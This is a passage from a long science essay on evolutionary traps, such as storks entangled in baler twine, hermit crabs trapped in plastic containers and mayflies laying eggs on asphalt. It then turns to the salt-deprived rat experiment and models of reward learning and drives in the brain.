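| White storks, Portugal (Heinze and colleagues) | 91% | 12% of 290 | Every week from hatching |
| American crows, California (Townsend and Barker) | 85% | 5.6% of 195 | At about 25 days, and in some nests also before 17 days |
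| White storks, Poland (Jagiello and colleagues) | 42–50% | 0.7% of 2,043 | At 25 to 40 days |

Stork chicks in Portugal became entangled at an average age of two weeks, and parents usually remove dead chicks from the nest. The Polish team would therefore have missed many early deaths, as they acknowledge. This probably explains part of the large gap between the two populations, but local materials may matter too. Rope caused 22 of the 35 entanglements in Portugal, and 17 of those involved baler twine, the polypropylene cord farmers use to tie hay.

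Human hair, like plastic, can entangle and kill birds. Peng, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological Trap in the Nest*, examined 193 barn swallow nests at two sites in China and found human hair in 43 of them, all but one on the densely populated island of Hainan. They recorded seven fatal entanglements of adults or nestlings, four in human hair on Hainan and three in fishing line at the northern site. They often had to untangle hair from the feet of living nestlings.

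These are the first reported deaths of barn swallows from human hair in their nests, but horsehair had killed barn swallows before. Peng and colleagues cite a New Mexico study where all 21 nests contained horsehair and at least two nestlings died in it, and a case in Washington State where a loop of horsehair hanging from a nest's rim strangled an adult.

### Strength that the bird doesn't test

Baler twine is long and flexible and frays into fine strands, so a bird that chose material for its length, flexibility or softness would probably accept it. Townsend and Barker suggest that birds take such materials because they resemble the vines, grasses and strips of bark they normally use.

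Twine is more dangerous than dry grass because it doesn't give way. Grass caught around a nestling's foot usually snaps or soon rots, but polypropylene twine holds, and the leg keeps growing inside the loop. Heinze and colleagues also note that twine separates in the nest into many strong strands, each of which can form another loop.

Birds could only have evolved to reject fibres that were too strong if their ancestors had often met such fibres, and if the birds that rejected them had raised more young. They would rarely have met any if nearly every natural fibre broke under a nestling's weight. A preference for stronger material could even have been useful, because it would have helped hold the nest together and no available grass was strong enough to make it dangerous. Sheard and colleagues cite a Polish study of great grey shrikes in which plastic string strengthened the nests but also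 killed nestlings and breeding females.

Horsehair complicates this explanation, since it is a natural fibre and can evidently strangle a swallow. Perhaps swallows seldom found much of it until people kept horses beside the buildings where swallows nest. Or perhaps a soft, warm lining helps enough broods to outweigh an occasional death, in which case selection would not have removed the preference even given time. A bird could in principle learn to avoid a dangerous fibre, but the harm comes weeks after the bird chooses the material, and finches have trouble working out why a brood failed.

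If a finch judges cigarette butts by their smell or by how much the ticks bite, it can't detect damage to its chicks' DNA. Leafcutting bees, which sometimes build brood cells in plastic straws, can also miss a danger to their young. *The role of cognition in nesting* reports that plastic can keep parasites out, but that straws also trap moisture, and the resulting mould can kill the young.

One could test the explanation about strength by offering storks cords that look and bend alike but break under different loads. If the explanation is right, the storks should take them equally. The test could include sisal, the plant fibre farmers used for baling before plastic replaced it. Heinze and colleagues suggest returning to sisal because it decays, but it would still need testing, because fresh sisal might be strong enough to trap a two-week-old chick.

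### How much breeding success changes

Entanglement is usually disastrous for the nestling but can have a much smaller effect on the whole population. Of the crow nestlings that did not become entangled, 55 per cent fledged. If the eleven entangled ones had done equally well, about six more would have fledged, raising success across all 195 from 52 to 55 per cent. The true loss was probably larger, since parents or predators could have removed other entangled nestlings before anyone checked.

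Heinze and colleagues compared nestling deaths with the number of ropes in 455 Portuguese stork nests where they had not intervened. Each extra rope was associated with a 17 per cent increase in a nestling's odds of dying. The average nest had about one rope, so the typical effect was modest. Laying a week later was associated with a somewhat larger increase of about 26 per cent. But some nests had as many as 22 ropes, and if the trend holds, the odds would be nearly five times as high with ten ropes than with none. Farms with more twine might also differ in food or disturbance, and comparing nests within colonies could only partly account for this.

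In Poland, Jagiello and colleagues found no significant relationship between the amount of debris and the number of eggs or fledglings. This is weak evidence that debris is harmless, because the researchers removed it at every visit to protect the nestlings. Older females were also more likely to have debris in their nests, and if they were better parents, their skill could have hidden some of the damage.

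The positive correlation between butts and fledging in finches has a similar problem, because more capable parents might both collect more butts and feed their chicks better. But finches add butts when they have ticks, so the nests with the most butts may have started with the worst infestations, in which case the correlation would understate the benefit. The 2017 experiment doesn't resolve this, because it varied the ticks rather than the butts, which would be necessary to measure their effect on chicks.

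The studies of butts and twine therefore leave it uncertain whether these materials help or harm breeding overall. Peng and colleagues call man-made nest material an ecological trap when it does more harm than good, but they counted deaths among swallows without comparing the breeding success of nests with and without hair. A fairly simple experiment would help for twine. Researchers could remove it from a random half of the nests every week, starting before the eggs hatch, and count how many young fledge from each half.

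## Man-made objects mistaken for shells, mates, water and food

A stork that builds with baler twine still gets a nest, though the twine sometimes kills a chick. Other animals court bottles or lay their eggs on roads, which achieves nothing or kills them. Ethologists were causing such mistakes on purpose long before litter made them common.

### Exaggerated stimuli and stray eggs

A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's beak to get food. In experiments by the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen and others, chicks responded more to a false beak with an enhanced red spot than to a realistic one. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant* describes this work and adds that adult birds preferred to sit on a gigantic cube-shaped "egg". Ethologists call such an object a *supernormal stimulus*. It exaggerates the feature an animal responds to, and so gets a stronger response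 than the real thing.

Like the greylag goose, other ground-nesting birds roll stray eggs back to the nest. According to *The role of cognition in nesting*, some will also retrieve non-egg objects that are similar enough to an egg. Gerard Baerends, a student of Tinbergen's, used this habit to test what herring gulls look for in an egg. His team put two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the gull rolled in first. Gulls tended to choose the larger dummy, even when it was much bigger than any gull's egg, and they preferred green dummies to ones in the natural brown.

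Such a loose standard may do a gull little harm, because a pebble in the nest is a smaller problem than losing a chick from an egg left outside. Mistakes are more harmful where cuckoos or other brood parasites leave their eggs for a host to raise, and *The role of cognition in nesting* suggests that this risk may favour birds that examine objects near the nest more carefully.

The reason a gull prefers an egg larger than it could ever lay is less obvious. Let *f(x)* be the benefit of choosing an object of size *x*, and *v(x)* how attractive the animal finds it. Selection can adjust *v* only at sizes that occur. If *f* rises across that range, an animal whose *v* also rises will choose well, and its reaction to larger objects makes no difference. If people then make a larger object, the animal will prefer it as long as *v* keeps rising beyond that range, even if *f* is zero at that size.

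Shell-dwelling cichlids offered printed shells tended to choose the largest. Bose and colleagues suggest that a preference for supernormal stimuli may arise when, in natural conditions, an animal gains more by favouring slightly exaggerated objects than it loses by occasionally picking one that is too extreme. This could explain the cichlids' choice. Alternatively, the animal's senses may simply respond more to a stronger input, whether or not selection favoured the preference.

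Exaggerated signals don't always produce a stronger response. Earlier studies had suggested that the begging calls of cuckoo chicks act as a supernormal stimulus and make foster parents bring more food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested this by playing cuckoo calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts. The swallows did not feed their chicks more often, and the males fed them less. Apparently, a signal can be so unlike the usual one that it weakens the animal's response.

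### Hermit crabs in bottles and bottle caps

Hermit crabs have soft abdomens and live in empty snail shells, which they exchange for larger ones as they grow. The crab needs a hollow object of the right size. Land hermit crabs also use the smell of a dead hermit crab as a sign of an available shell, because a death usually leaves one vacant.

Hermit crabs on remote islands climb into plastic bottles and tubs that have washed ashore, cannot get back up the slippery sides, and die. In 2020, Jennifer Lavers and coworkers estimated from sample surveys that containers had trapped about 508,000 crabs on the Cocos (Keeling) Islands and 61,000 on Henderson Island. One container held 526 crabs. The smell of a dead crab normally leads others to a vacant shell, so each death in a container probably draws in more crabs.

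Old tyres also catch hermit crabs. For *Marine-dumped waste tyres cause the ghost fishing of hermit crabs*, Sogabe and Takatsuji (2021) anchored six tyres to the seabed off northern Japan and counted 1,278 crabs in them over a year. Crabs they put into a tyre in an aquarium could not get out. But a crab might enter a tyre while wandering or looking for food, so these deaths may not involve any mistake about shells.

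Hermit crabs also use plastic as the shell itself. Zuzanna Jagiello and two colleagues searched photographs posted online and reported in 2024 that they had found 386 hermit crabs wearing artificial shells. About 85 per cent of these shells were plastic, mostly caps. The crabs belonged to 10 of the world's 16 or so species of land hermit crab. The photographs can't show how common the habit is, because people are more likely to photograph a crab in a bottle cap than one in an ordinary shell.

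A cap that covers a crab's abdomen serves at least some of the purposes of a shell, as the printed shells did for the cichlids. Nobody has shown that it protects the crab from predators or drying out as well as a real shell would, but the crab can leave an uncomfortable cap for something better. The crab in the bottle may have been following the same preference for hollow objects, but the steep sides kept it from leaving.

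### Jewel beetles on beer bottles

In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described males of a large jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, trying to mate with beer bottles at a roadside in Western Australia. The bottles were a shiny brown like the female's wing cases, and had rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the dimpled wing cases do. Gwynne and Rentz put out four bottles, and two attracted beetles within half an hour. The males ignored a wine bottle of a different brown.

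A bottle is much larger than a female beetle, so it may have been a supernormal stimulus. The observations don't establish this, because they covered only about six beetles and nobody offered the males a choice between a bottle and a real female.

The males stayed on the bottles until somebody removed them. If a male stops courting only when he mates or the female leaves, he would keep trying with a bottle because neither can happen. The researchers recorded harm to only two males. One kept trying to mate while ants bit his genitals, and the other lay dead nearby, covered in ants. The wasted time might have had little effect on the population, as long as enough males still found females.

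### Mayflies on asphalt

Light reflected off a smooth horizontal surface is *polarised*, meaning that it vibrates mostly in one direction, in this case horizontally. Before people built roads and glass buildings, water was by far the main source of such light on land. All known insects that depend on fresh water have evolved eyes that detect this light, according to *Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018).

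In *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998) studied six species of mayfly at a mountain creek near Budapest, where a road ran a few metres from the water. The mayflies swarmed and mated above the creek and the road, and females laid eggs on the asphalt even when it was completely dry. They favoured the darkest, smoothest patches, and a female that flew past the edge of such a patch would turn back. A single packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and all eggs laid on a road die.

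To find out what attracted the mayflies, the researchers put sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many landed on a ten-centimetre square of each in half a minute. The landings in this table are totals from 24 such counts of one species on a single evening. Brightness is relative to the foil.

| Surface | Brightness | Share of reflected light that is polarised | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
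| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

The plastic and the black cloth were equally dark, so darkness cannot explain the difference. Nor can brightness, because the mayflies would then have gone to the foil. The sheets did not differ in temperature. When the researchers lifted the black plastic and moved it slowly, the swarm followed. When they held it upright, so that the reflected light was no longer horizontally polarised, the mayflies lost interest.

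Female mayflies touched the asphalt several times before they laid, so they could have noticed that it was dry. Apparently wetness has no effect on their evaluator, or too little to outweigh what they see. A check for wetness would have given little advantage while almost everything that looked like water was water. Mayflies can't learn from the mistake, because adults live only briefly and never see their eggs hatch.

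Dry asphalt polarised 31 per cent of the light it reflected, which is at the low end of the 30 to 80 per cent that natural water polarises, so by this measure it isn't a supernormal stimulus. The road had other advantages, such as an open sky above it and warm air that kept the mayflies active for about 15 minutes longer than at the creek.

Solar panels can polarise nearly all the light they reflect, so Robertson and colleagues tested whether insects prefer more polarisation than water ever produces. They put out oil-filled trays in five shades beside five tributaries of the Hudson River and caught 6,720 aquatic flies. All seven families common enough to analyse landed more often in trays that polarised more light, even beyond the natural range. In two families, biting midges and long-legged flies, numbers fell between about 90 and 100 per cent polarisation, so their preference seems to peak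 at a level that no pond reaches.

A preference for strong polarisation is probably useful in nature. Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* that strongly polarised reflections can indicate deeper or calmer water. They also say the effect of panels on insect populations is still unclear, since a count of landings doesn't show how many young a population has lost.

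### Plastic that smells of food

Marine algae release dimethyl sulfide, particularly when krill and other small animals graze on them. Some petrels and shearwaters search for food by following its smell. Science News' *Ocean plastic emits chemical that tricks seabirds into eating trash* describes how Matthew Savoca and coworkers left beads of three common plastics in the sea off California for a couple of weeks. The plastic then gave off dimethyl sulfide, probably because algae had settled on it.

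Savoca's team also compared seabird species in *Marine plastic debris emits a keystone infochemical for olfactory foraging seabirds* (2016) and found that those that respond to the smell eat plastic more often. X-Ray Mag's *Sniffing out a deadly meal of microplastics* gives the difference as almost sixfold. But these species may also differ in feeding habits that affect how much plastic they eat, and a comparison between species can't easily separate those habits from the response to smell. In *Ecological drivers of marine debris ingestion in Procellariiform Seabirds*, 86 per cent of the storm petrels had swallowed debris, the highest share of any group. They feed only at the surface, where plastic floats, and eat mostly crustaceans, and both habits are associated with eating debris.

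In an experiment reported in 2020, Joseph Pfaller and coworkers varied the smells they presented to captive loggerhead turtles. The turtles reacted to the smell of sea-soaked plastic much as they did to the smell of food, and showed less interest in clean plastic or plain water. They only sniffed the air above their tank, so the result shows that the smell can start a search for food, but not that it makes a turtle swallow plastic.

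Colour and texture probably matter once an animal is close. *Anthropogenic Debris Ingestion by Avifauna in Eastern Australia* found that soft plastic was the most common debris in nets towed at the surface, making up 41 per cent, while hard plastic made up 64 per cent of the debris inside marine birds. Either the birds choose hard pieces or hard pieces stay in the gut longer.

The harm from eating plastic is hard to measure. *Alterations in characteristics of plastic ingestion and decreasing body condition* studied young short-tailed shearwaters washed up on Phillip Island in Australia, where a 2010 survey had found plastic in every stranded fledgling it examined. The title refers to a decline in the birds' condition. But healthy fledglings don't wash up on beaches, and a chick might be thin because its parents found too little food.

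Shearwater chicks eat what their parents bring back from the sea, so an adult that picks up plastic can pass much of it on to its chick. If the chick dies from the plastic, the parent cannot tell which mouthful was responsible.

### How sickness corrects a choice of food

Animals can be very good at learning which foods are bad for them. In 1966 the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a click at every lick. They then made some of the rats ill with radiation or a drug and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet taste but would drink plain water with the light and click. The shocked rats would drink the sweet water but avoided plain water with the light and click.

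This is called *conditioned taste aversion*, and later experiments showed that rats can learn it from one bout of illness that begins hours after the meal. Rats are already biased towards blaming illness on something they ate, whereas a finch that has lost a brood has no comparable guide to the cause. Rats don't need an innate list of poisons, because they can learn from nausea to avoid a food their species has never met. This kind of learning can also blame the wrong food, as when people catch a stomach bug after a good dinner and can't face the dish again.

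This correction doesn't work for plastic if eating it causes no prompt nausea. Even if it did, a petrel that learned to avoid the smell of dimethyl sulfide would also avoid its food. It would need to learn a difference between plastic and krill that it could detect before swallowing.

*Exploiting common senses* describes how conservationists use taste aversion to change what wild animals eat. Northern quolls, small marsupial predators in Australia, can learn to avoid food that makes them sick, but they often die the first time they attack a large cane toad, a poisonous species that people introduced in 1935. In 2010 Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine reported feeding captive quolls a dead toad too small to kill them, laced with a chemical that causes nausea. After release, these quolls survived longer than untrained ones.

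### What makes a trap

Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman grouped cases like these in 2002 under the name *evolutionary trap*. Forgan and colleagues describe such a trap as a case where the environment changes so quickly that a once-helpful response to a cue now lowers an animal's survival or reproduction. When the response is a choice of where to live or breed, biologists call it an *ecological trap*.

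The Ethogram's *Like a Moth to Flame* (2017) explains that people can set such a trap by changing the cue, by changing the quality of the habitat, or by adding something the animal can't tell from the real cue. Asphalt is an example of the last. *The role of cognition in nesting* describes a change in habitat quality. Great tits nested in patches of forest with an outbreak of sawflies, whose larvae they eat, but the larvae had damaged the vegetation so badly that food ran short, and the tits raised fewer chicks, in poorer condition.

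In 2006 Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto set out what researchers need to show before they call something a trap. The animals must find the bad option at least as attractive as a better one that is available, and those that choose it must do worse than those that choose the alternative. A bird that nests in thin woodland because stronger birds have taken the good sites is in poor habitat rather than a trap, since it would move if a better site came free. In a trap, animals may compete for the worst places.

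This matters most when a population is small. When few animals remain in a mixture of good and poor habitat, they can all move into the good sites and do better, but if they are facing a trap, they keep choosing it and the population can decline to extinction. Hale, Treml and Swearer (2015), in *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps*, modelled populations spread over many patches and found that traps did the most damage when they were common, highly attractive and very harmful to the animals that chose them.

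Of the four cases, the mayflies come closest to meeting Robertson and Hutto's conditions. They bred over the road as readily as over a creek a few metres away, and eggs laid on the road could not survive. Nobody has tested whether crabs prefer bottles to shells, or beetles prefer bottles to females. Evidence is also missing on how much better a seabird would do if it ignored the plastic and ate the other food available.

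### How learning or selection can end a trap

An animal can learn to avoid a trap only if it survives its mistake and gets another chance to choose. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps involve a choice the animal makes only once in its life, which leaves no room for learning. Short-lived mayflies are close to this extreme.

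How the animal chooses also affects how long a trap lasts. *Trapped by habitat choice* compares three mechanisms:

- If genes fix the preference directly, the trap can be very stable.
- If animals come to prefer the kind of place they grew up in, the trap is weaker. A few will end up in the better habitat by accident, and their more numerous offspring will then prefer it.
- If animals judge a place by how well they themselves do in it, there should be no trap, unless they judge their own performance wrongly.

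The last mechanism works like a thermostat, but the animal must be able to observe a result in time to move, and an insect laying eggs may have no such result to observe.

Selection can end a trap if some animals inherit a tendency to avoid it and the population lasts long enough for that tendency to spread. Ben Phillips and Richard Shine reported in 2006 that red-bellied black snakes from places with cane toads were less willing to eat them, and tolerated more of their poison, than snakes from places without toads. The toads had been there for fewer than 23 generations of snakes. In the laboratory, the snakes did not learn to avoid toads, so evolution is the more likely explanation.

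### White lines on solar panels

People can also change the object instead of the animal. In 2010, a team led by Gábor Horváth tried this by dividing shiny black surfaces with white lines, which reflect light without polarising it much. Enviweb's *Reducing the potential 'ecological trap' of solar panels* gives the results of this test and of a comparison between a plain black solar panel and one with white margins around its cells.

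| Insect | Test surface: black compared with gridded | Solar panel: black compared with white margins |
|---|---|---|
| Mayflies | 16.7 times as many | 6.6 times as many |
| Caddisflies | 26.5 times as many | Not given |
| Long-legged flies | 10.3 times as many | 2.7 times as many |
| Horseflies | Not given | 8.7 times as many |

The researchers counted touchdowns for horseflies because they could not capture them as they did the other insects. The white margins reduced the panel's performance by an estimated 1.8 per cent.

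The lines might work because insects dislike small patches of water, or because the lines lower the average polarisation of the whole surface. Forgan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with oil-filled trays beside the Shenandoah River in Virginia. White lines covered between 0 and 11 per cent of each tray, and in half of the lined designs they cut the black area into separate pieces. For long-legged flies, covering 2.2 per cent of the tray reduced captures by 57.6 per cent on average, whether or not the lines divided the surface, which favours the averaging explanation. For the other aquatic flies, dividing the surface reduced captures at 2.2 per cent white but increased them at 6.5 per cent. This group combined several families with fewer than 200 flies between them, so the pattern may not mean much.

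Another option is to change the whole surface. *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* reports that covers with a texture copied from rose petals were almost unattractive to horseflies and one species of mayfly. Matt glass is less reliable. It attracts far fewer horseflies in direct sunlight, but some mayflies prefer it in diffuse light, according to *Biodiversity and Solar Energy* (2026), a review by the French Biodiversity Research Foundation.

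FRB also notes that most experiments on these measures used simulated panels. Forgan and colleagues add that nobody has measured how attractive panels are to aquatic insects in the landscapes where panels are installed. Many commercial panels already have pale lines between their cells for engineering reasons, and these lines may repel insects. Researchers could test this by counting the eggs on working panels near a stream, with and without extra white lines, and checking whether adding lines increases the number of eggs in the water.

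## Salt-deprived rats and a need they had never felt

The mayflies and jewel beetles were responding to new objects. An animal's body can also enter a new condition, and a drive may then have to change how the animal treats something it already knows.

Animals need sodium, and a severe shortage can kill them. When sodium runs low, the hormones aldosterone and angiotensin II rise and act on the brain to produce a *salt appetite*, in which the animal seeks out salt and enjoys concentrations it would normally find disgusting. Wild animals often run short. *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) mentions Kenyan elephants that chewed salty rock in a volcanic cave and reportedly followed the smell of the volcano's smoke back for more. Laboratory rats get enough sodium in their feed, so most never run short.

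Salt is useful for finding out what a drive contains, because a rat in its first shortage can't have learned from earlier ones that salt would help.

### A lever that meant disgusting salt

Robinson and Berridge fitted 12 female rats with tubes for squirting liquid into their mouths. During training, a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, followed by a squirt of 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution. A third lever predicted nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did, so pressing a lever had no effect.

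The rats soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected them one night with deoxycorticosterone, a hormone, and furosemide, a diuretic. Together these drugs imitate the signals that a sodium shortage sends to the brain. The next day, the researchers tested the rats by presenting the levers without any liquid.

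The rats had not yet tasted salt while deprived of it when the salt lever first appeared in this new state. They went to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the right part of the wall before the lever came out. Most of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes good, although their mouths were empty.

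The rats' interest in the sugar lever did not increase, and they went on ignoring the control lever, so the injections had not just made them excitable or fond of levers in general. Robinson and Berridge accept that nibbling the sugar lever during training may have made it easier for the rats to treat another lever as attractive, but that doesn't explain why they picked the one that predicted salt.

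Later that day, the researchers paired the lever with the salt solution again. The rats now mostly reacted to the taste with pleasure, but tasting it did not make the lever any more attractive. That night they drank about 21 ml of a weaker salt solution, compared with less than 3 ml normally. Their intake returned to normal over the next two to five days as their sodium recovered. When they saw the salt lever again after five days of free access to salt, they partly went back to avoiding it, although they had not tasted the 9 per cent solution since the day of the test. They may have avoided it less than before because they now also remembered that solution tasting good.

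The experiment used only twelve rats, but nearly all of them changed in the same way, and the result fits earlier work. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes studies in which rats short of sodium drank bitter or sour liquids that had once come mixed with salt, even though these rats had never tasted salt during a shortage either. The new finding in the 2013 experiment is that the change can overcome a strong learned disgust.

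A wild animal that approached a cue for salt would usually get closer to salt. The metal lever wasn't salty, so the rats got no salt by gnawing it. Their evaluator had handled a completely artificial cue correctly, but none of their behaviors could get salt out of this apparatus.

### Why past rewards predict avoidance

In *temporal-difference learning*, a standard model of how animals learn from reward, an animal stores a single value for each cue and adjusts it after each experience. If nothing else of interest follows the reward, the rule is

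*V ← V + α(r − V)*

where *V* is the value of the cue, *r* is the reward that followed it and *α* is the speed of learning. Suppose a squirt of strong salt is worth −10 and *α* is 0.1. The lever starts at zero, drops to −1 after one squirt, and reaches −9.95 after fifty.

The injections don't change the lever's value, because the formula contains only rewards the rat has already received. When the lever next appears, its value is still −9.95 and the rat should back away. Seeing the lever without getting salt would move the value towards zero, but never above it. If salt now tasted good enough to be worth +10, the rat would need seven pleasant squirts before the lever's value became positive, but the real rats approached the lever before the first squirt.

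The result makes sense if the rat stores what the lever predicts separately from what that outcome is worth. It would then work out the lever's value on the spot:

*value = expected salt × current worth of salt + expected sugar × current worth of sugar*

Suppose sugar is always worth 8, while salt is worth −10 normally and +10 in a shortage.

| Lever | Expected salt | Expected sugar | Value with normal sodium | Value when short of sodium |
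|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 1 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Sugar | 0 | 1 | +8 | +8 |
| Control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the main pattern. What the rat has learned about each lever stays the same overnight. Only the value of salt changes, and this affects only the salt lever. Once the rat's sodium level recovers, the salt lever becomes unattractive again without further learning.

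Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that brains do something like this. In their model, an animal uses temporal-difference learning to keep a separate running estimate for each kind of reward, then weights the estimates by its current needs. Their simulated rat approached the salt lever at once, while one with a single stored value kept avoiding it. This is a weak test, because they had given the first rat a separate estimate for salt. They also reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey. In seven of these, the response depended on whether the monkey expected juice or banana, as well as on how much it valued the reward. The model predicts this, but so few neurons from one animal provide only preliminary evidence.

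Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, argue instead that the rats in the salt experiment must have used a "model-based" process, one that represents which outcome is coming, because a stored value doesn't record whether it came from salt or something else. Millidge and colleagues answer that a running total of expected salt is enough, and that the rat need not know which event will follow the lever. Both sides agree that the rats had kept the saltiness of the outcome separate from its nastiness.

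The 2009 model instead adjusts the stored value by a factor *κ* that represents the state of the body. In the version that Robinson and Berridge use, the brain adds log *κ* to the past reward. Multiplying by *κ* would not work because the past reward is negative and *κ* is positive, so the result would still be negative. As Dayan and Berridge point out, this describes the change in value without explaining how the brain produces it. The factor has to change the value of salt but not sugar, so something must already identify the outcome.

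Keeping separate estimates works only if a need has its own estimate before it first arises. This is plausible for sodium because, although the shortage was new to these rats, their ancestors had presumably lived through many. Only the lever was new in evolutionary terms. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a drive can connect an inherited need to an arbitrary new cue, but it gives no reason to expect that a rat would respond as well to a shortage its ancestors had never faced.

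### When animals have to taste first

Other experiments seem to show that rats cannot do this. In one, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Byrnes, who compares this experiment with the salt study in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), reports that the thirsty rats pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had received sugar water and pellets while thirsty in earlier sessions with no lever or chain present, strongly preferred the lever.

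Psychologists call this *incentive learning*. The animal has to learn from experience how good something is in a particular state before it will work harder to get it. Dayan and Berridge describe a similar result from a 1952 maze experiment. Rats that had always been thirsty in the maze kept going to the water when they were hungry, and ignored the food. They switched only after they had eaten the food there while hungry.

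This requirement sometimes applies to salt too. Robinson and Berridge cite studies in which rats in their first sodium shortage had to taste salt in that state before they would perform actions to get it. So the type of need alone can't explain the difference.

#### Cues and actions

Robinson and Berridge think the important difference is that their rats had a distinctive cue, which could itself become attractive. A rat deciding whether to press a lever for salt has to rely on its memory of the result, which it remembers as disgusting. Dickinson and Balleine also argue in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994) that hunger and thirst control actions through two processes, one of which works through cues associated with the reward.

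An experiment that Dickinson and Nicholas reported in 1983 supports this distinction. In Byrnes's simplified description, rats had access to salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For one group, pressing a lever opened the door to the salt water, while the other door opened by itself from time to time. For the second group, the lever opened the door to the plain water, and the salt-water door opened by itself. The researchers then made the rats short of sodium, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever.

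Both groups pressed the lever equally often. If the rats had been using what they knew about it, those that had pressed it for salt should have pressed more. The rats did press more when they were short of sodium, and when they had received more salt water in training. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage was enough to make them expect salt, which would have made them generally eager to act, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on. An experimenter who had tested only the rats that had pressed for salt might have concluded that they were pressing to get salt.

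#### How soon the outcome comes

Byrnes's preferred explanation is that the expectation of a specific taste fades quickly when there are delays or extra steps, whereas a general sense that something is a good idea can extend much further back from the reward. In the salt experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as it withdrew. In the sugar-water experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a tray and push open a flap before it could drink.

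The best evidence for this comes from the flap the rats pushed to reach the food. In a 1992 experiment by Balleine, rats trained while hungry still pressed the lever often when full, but did not then open the flap. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when hungry, but often opened the flap. Pushing the flap and pressing the lever are both actions, so the distinction between cues and actions doesn't explain the result by itself. The rats might have smelled food behind the flap. But according to Byrnes, a more careful experiment in 1995 confirmed that incentive learning affected the actions closest to the food only slightly, and earlier actions more.

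Dickinson noticed something similar on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon and was sick that evening from drinking too much wine. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. His body had evidently learned to associate watermelon with sickness, but this did not affect his plans until he saw the fruit.

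#### Uncertainty and blurred expectations

Dayan and Berridge discuss two further explanations. One, from a 2005 paper by Nathaniel Daw and colleagues, is that the thirsty rat does work out that sugar water would be good, but isn't confident in the estimate because the situation is new. Habit then controls its behaviour until it tastes the sugar water and can be sure. The rat might be less uncertain when responding to a cue, because it doesn't also have to judge whether its own action will work.

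The other explanation is that long training makes the expectation less specific. A rat that has pressed a lever hundreds of times may expect "something tasty" rather than sugar water in particular. A change from hunger to thirst would then make little difference, because the rat no longer expects an outcome that meets a particular need.

These explanations are compatible, and most of the experiments weren't designed to separate them. Timing most directly explains the difference between the lever and the flap. Uncertainty could also explain it, if a rat is more confident about the outcome when the food is one step away.

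### A trained predictor that reports to a fixed drive

The salt experiment is a clear example of the addressing problem, since genes can specify a need for sodium but cannot know which of the rat's neurons will come to represent a metal lever. Byrnes's solution combines learned and innate parts:

1. Salt on the tongue produces a signal in nerves whose wiring genes can specify.
2. A small predictor, probably in the striatum or amygdala, receives this signal along with many others from the cortex. Each time the rat tastes salt, the predictor adjusts its connections so that it will respond a little earlier next time, to whatever tends to come before salt.
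3. The predictor's output goes to a fixed place in the hypothalamus or brainstem.
4. A fixed circuit there combines this output with the state of the body. If sodium is low, it responds to the expectation of salt by sending back a signal that favours whatever the rat is doing or considering.

During training, the predictor learned to associate the lever with salt. On Byrnes's account, it gave the same output after the injections as before, and only the fixed circuit's response to that output changed. Genes had to provide the taste signal that trains the predictor, the connection that carries its output to the fixed circuit, and the rule about sodium, but the rat learned about the lever from experience.

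Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds of these specialised predictors and a much larger one that estimates how well things are going in general. The general predictor learns from past rewards, so the rat has to drink sugar water while thirsty before the predictor can estimate its value in that state. This would explain incentive learning. The hypothalamus already contains the rule that drinking is good when the rat is thirsty, and the cortex already predicts sugar water, but the prediction doesn't reach the circuit that holds the rule.

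*Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which presented an earlier version of the theory, considered two other ways for the fixed circuit to detect that the rat expects salt. The circuit might read the cortex's prediction of what the tongue will report next, but Byrnes knew of no independent evidence that the cortex outputs such a prediction. Or the brainstem might reward the cortex for sending a special signal whenever the rat tasted salt. But the cortex could then learn to send the signal during any shortage, whether or not the rat was thinking about salt, because doing so would bring a reward.

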